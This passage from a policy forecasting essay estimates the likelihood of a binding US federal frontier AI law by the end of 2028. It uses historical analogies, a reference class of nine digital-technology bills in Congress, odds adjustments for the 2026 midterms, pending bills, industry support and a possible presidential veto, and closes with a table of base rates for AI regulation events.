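| Internet | The US government paid for the early networks, handed them to private firms in 1995 and left technical standards to voluntary bodies. | Little special law, with engineers and companies writing the standards |
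| Encryption | US officials treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, then gave up most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. | Early controls by the executive branch, which later collapse |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers paused risky experiments, met in 1975 to agree on limits, and saw government guidelines adopt them. | Rules that researchers write for themselves, and no statute |

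The events of 2026 partly support three of the four. The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic used export controls and lasted 18 days, which looks like a short version of the encryption case. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September looks more like genetic engineering. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such a threshold works only if officials can track the hardware, as they track fissionable material.

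Vermeer suggests choosing among the analogies by asking questions such as whether the technology poses serious security risks, whether it is costly to develop, and whether it depends on physical things that officials can control. All three are true of nuclear technology, but only the first is true of encryption. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and tied to hardware that governments can monitor, Vermeer thinks parts of the nuclear model may fit. If its risks are minimal, he considers the internet the better guide. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, he prefers the genetic engineering model and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

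These questions are sensible but don't help a forecaster much, because the answers depend on what AI will be like in several years. Someone who picks the nuclear analogy has already made a forecast about AI's costs and dangers. A well-chosen analogy can also mislead on the details. President Kennedy thought 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them.

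The bigger problem is that a single history shows only that something happened once, which isn't enough to estimate how often it happens. A base rate requires a class of many cases, even if each resembles AI less closely than the best single analogy does.

### Nine attempts in Congress

For a federal AI law, the most useful reference class is probably Congress's earlier attempts to regulate digital technologies. Those bills went through the committees that handle AI bills, faced the same filibuster, and often drew lobbying from the same companies. The main weakness of the class is that none of these bills concerned a technology that experts thought might cause a catastrophe.

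The calculation uses the annual hazard, as the lag estimates did, but the clock starts with a bill instead of an invention. The years at risk are those when a serious proposal existed and Congress had not yet enacted one, so three statutes in 100 years at risk would give a hazard, h, of 3% a year. The chance of a statute within t years is then:

Chance over t years = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If a subject has a 3% chance of getting its law each year, the chance over a two-year Congress is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. Over ten years it is about 26% rather than 30%, because subjects that get a law are not counted in later years.

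In the table, a serious bill is one that drew sponsors from both parties. Its years at risk run from the year it was introduced through the year it was enacted, or through 2025, the last full year, if it had not been enacted by then.

| Subject | First serious bill | Enacted | Years at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General consumer privacy | 1999 | No | 27 |
| Children's privacy online | 1998 | 1998, Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | 1 |
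| Children's safety online | 2022 | No | 4 |
| Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts: exception for sex trafficking | 2017 | 2018, FOSTA | 2 |
| Section 230: wider reform | 2020 | No | 6 |
| Self-driving cars | 2017 | No | 9 |
| Notice of data breaches | 2005 | No | 21 |
| Stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar | 2019 | 2025, GENIUS Act | 7 |
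| Intimate deepfakes | 2023 | 2025, TAKE IT DOWN Act | 3 |
| Total | | 4 statutes | 80 |

Four statutes in 80 years at risk gives a hazard of 5% a year, or about 10% over a two-year Congress. Another historian could shift several of the start dates by one to three years, but the two long rows, on privacy and data breaches, account for most of the total, and nobody disputes that both are old and unfinished.

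Some of the failed bills came close to becoming law. The House passed a self-driving car bill in 2017 without a recorded vote, but the Senate never took it up. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor. The Senate passed a children's safety bill by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. So a lopsided vote in one committee or chamber is weaker evidence that a bill will become law than it seems. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

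Three of the four successes protect children or victims of sexual abuse, and the fourth, the GENIUS Act, gave a growing industry the legal status it had been asking for. None imposed broad safety duties on companies that opposed them. A law on frontier AI doesn't fit either type neatly, which is a reason to think 10% is too high.

The rate may also be too low, because the nine subjects include the best-known unresolved issues in technology policy, and people forget the laws that passed easily. Congress also limited indecent material online in 1996, tried again with a narrower law in 1998, pushed schools and libraries to install filters in 2000, regulated spam in 2003 and forced a sale or ban of TikTok in 2024. Courts blocked both indecency laws, so they would count for less in a forecast of which laws last. Adding these five laws and their 17 years at risk nearly doubles the hazard, but the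 result is an upper limit because the added laws are all successes.

| Version of the class | Statutes | Years at risk | Annual hazard | Chance over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three narrow statutes on children's privacy, sex trafficking and deepfakes | 1 | 74 | 1.4% | 3% |
| All nine subjects | 4 | 80 | 5% | 10% |
| All nine, plus five laws that people tend to forget | 9 | 97 | 9% | 18% |

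A reasonable starting range for a two-year Congress is therefore 3% to 18%, with 10% in the middle. Chance alone would justify a range about as wide, because if the 80 years were a random sample, four statutes would be consistent with a true hazard of about 1.4% to 13% a year.

The annual chance that a law passes may also fall as a subject ages. All four statutes passed within seven years of the first serious bill. The nine subjects spent a combined 44 years in that early period, which gives a 9% chance per year, and a combined 36 years after it, when no law passed. Frontier AI is young by this measure, since senators from both parties introduced a bill on its extreme risks only in December 2024. The pattern may be an accident, though, because a constant 5% chance per year would produce 36 years without a law about 16% of the time.

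### A binding frontier AI law by the end of 2028

Suppose the event is a federal statute, enacted by 31 December 2028, that puts an enforceable duty on developers of frontier AI, such as testing their models or reporting incidents. An executive order or another accord would not count. The deadline is about two years away, so the reference class gives a base rate of 10%.

Four facts about late 2026 justify moving away from that figure. The size of each adjustment is a matter of judgement, because no data set supports any of the multipliers below. The multipliers apply to the odds instead of the probability, which keeps the result below 100%. For example, a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and doubling the odds to 2 to 9 gives a chance of about 18%.

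**The midterms double the odds.** Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. With a few races undecided, they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, and several bills that nearly passed before failed at that stage. The outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, had offered only "steady hands" on AI and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

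A majority is not enough in the Senate, where Democrats would need at least five Republicans to end a filibuster. Their recent record is also discouraging, since the privacy bill with the 53–2 committee vote died while they held both houses and the presidency. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) cites a similar warning from the journalist Casey Newton, that years of argument over social media after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), a study of major laws since the Second World War, found that Congress passed about as many when one party held the White House and another held Congress as when one party held everything. The split with a Republican president is therefore less of a handicap than it sounds, but a change of majority also helps less.

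**The bills multiply the odds by 1.5.** By early December members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares in the newsletter Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
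- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others.

The class includes only subjects that had a bill with sponsors from both parties, so the existence of bills is not by itself a reason to depart from the base rate. Having three developed texts ready after a run of real incidents is unusual, however. In all five cases where rules quickly followed a harm, someone had already written a related text.

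The weak point of the new FRONTIER Act is Republican support. The first version had three Republican sponsors and two Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. One of the Democrats, Scott Peters, praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a state patchwork, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The new version leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it. Many Republicans wanted preemption of state laws in exchange for federal duties, so the bill may lose votes without it. The SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, instead wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard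 Blumenthal in pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce all of these bills when the new Congress begins in January.

This forecast multiplies the odds by 1.5 to account for industry support. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It is rare for so much of an industry to ask for something like this before Congress has acted. In the four successes in the class, large companies were also either in favour or no longer opposed.

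But industry support has limits as a predictor. Carmakers and technology companies wanted the self-driving bill, and dozens of chief executives signed a public letter in 2019 asking for a federal privacy law, but neither became law. Companies also ask for laws they find acceptable. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic then promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Support of this kind raises the chance of some statute more than the chance of a strict one.

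The need for the president's signature multiplies a bill's odds of becoming law by ⅔. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. In September he called fears of a superintelligence that threatens humanity a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if every member voted.

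The multiplier is no lower than ⅔ for three reasons. First, Trump signed three of the four statutes in the class, those on sex trafficking, stablecoins and deepfakes, though he did not object to any of them. Second, the White House has moved some way towards the bills. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does, and report that a White House group has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Third, Congress can override a veto. Trump vetoed the annual defence act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021.

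| Step | Multiplier on the odds | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate from the nine subjects | – | 10% |
| Midterms | × 2 | 18% |
| Bills | × 1.5 | 25% |
| Industry support | × 1.5 | 33% |
| President's signature | × ⅔ | 25% |

Starting from 10%, these steps give about 25%. Starting from 3% or 18%, they give about 8% or 39%. The three upward steps may all partly reflect public alarm about AI, which would then be counted more than once. A forecaster who thinks so could keep only the steps for the midterms and the president, which would give 13%.

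In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a similar estimate, a 25% chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029, which is nearly the same deadline. Their question was broader, and they answered it before the midterms and the year's incidents, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

Other observers are more confident. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that strong AI legislation now looked much more likely, and Newsroom America reports that he predicted a frontier-model bill would pass in the first months of 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks only that the midterms could bring a federal standard. Neither gives a probability. The most common large error in past forecasts was to expect a national statute too soon. A law in early 2027 would be quick, though the GENIUS Act took only about five months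 from introduction to signature.

Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the window for AI legislation opens right after the midterms and closes with the primaries. If he is right, the chance of a law passing is much higher in 2027 than in 2028, and a forecaster should cut the 25% sharply if 2027 ends without one. However, Congress usually enacts many of its laws in the last weeks of its term, which suggests a law would come later.

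### If the technology moves faster than the hazard

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If a binding federal law on developing such AI has a 25% chance of passing over two years, or about 13% a year, the AI would probably arrive before the law.

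A law that passed in time might also take effect too late. Under the SAFE AI draft, the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. These delayed measures include the power most relevant to automated AI research, which would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

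People who trust base rates treat this gap as a forecast. Congress works to an electoral calendar, and nothing in the class suggests that it speeds up because a technology does. People who think AI breaks the pattern doubt that a year is the right unit. The 80 years at risk include long stretches in which little happened to privacy or data security, whereas AI companies reported several serious incidents within months in 2026. If shocks drive laws, a forecaster should count shocks rather than years.

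The disagreement can be put into numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that such AI arrives in 2027, and thinks its arrival would raise the chance of a law in 2028 to 50%. If it does not arrive, the chance in 2028 stays at 13%. The chance of a law by the end of 2028 is then:

13% + 87% × (60% × 50% + 40% × 13%) ≈ 44%

That is a larger change than any of the four steps made, and nearly all of it comes from the assumed 50%, for which there is no base rate. The closest evidence is from 2026 and is mixed. The White House issued an order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, but the incidents that followed had led to no federal statute on frontier AI by early December. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus in Congress as elusive. That Congress had different leaders from the next one, so it is only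 a weak guide to what the next one will do.

### A table of starting rates

Most questions about AI regulation don't concern a federal statute, and for several of them the earlier figures on states, the EU, start dates and policy diffusion are better-supported starting points. These figures come from counts, except the one for EU adoption, which is a round number chosen by judgement.

| Event | Starting rate | Main weakness |
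|---|---|---|
| A state AI bill becomes law in the session | 10–16% | States range from about 1% to 70% for bills in general, so the state's own rate is a better start. Bills with real duties for companies are at the low end. |
| A single federal AI bill becomes law under its own number | 2.5% | Congress often passes the text inside another bill. |
| Congress enacts a binding law on a given digital subject | 5% a year, or 10% per Congress (range 3–18%) | Only four statutes, and the list of subjects is a matter of choice. |
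| The EU adopts a law that the Commission has proposed | 80%, after about 20 months on average | One of the two AI-specific proposals of 2021 and 2022 failed. The date and content are much less certain than adoption. |
| A law's main duties start on the first date set | 60% overall, but 25% if companies get 20 months or more to prepare | Ten cases, of which only four had long waits, and delays attract more attention than punctual starts. |
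| A given state copies a given policy from other states | 5% a year | Adoptions come in bursts. Fourteen states passed privacy laws in 2023 and 2024, and none did in 2025. |

Forecasters can multiply these rates when a question has several parts. A new EU proposal that would give companies two years to prepare has about an 80% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 25% chance of starting on time, so the chance of both is about 20%. There is no comparable base rate for whether other countries will copy the AI Act, because the countries that have legislated so far are too few and too different to give one, and the 5% rate comes from American states, which share a constitution and a language.
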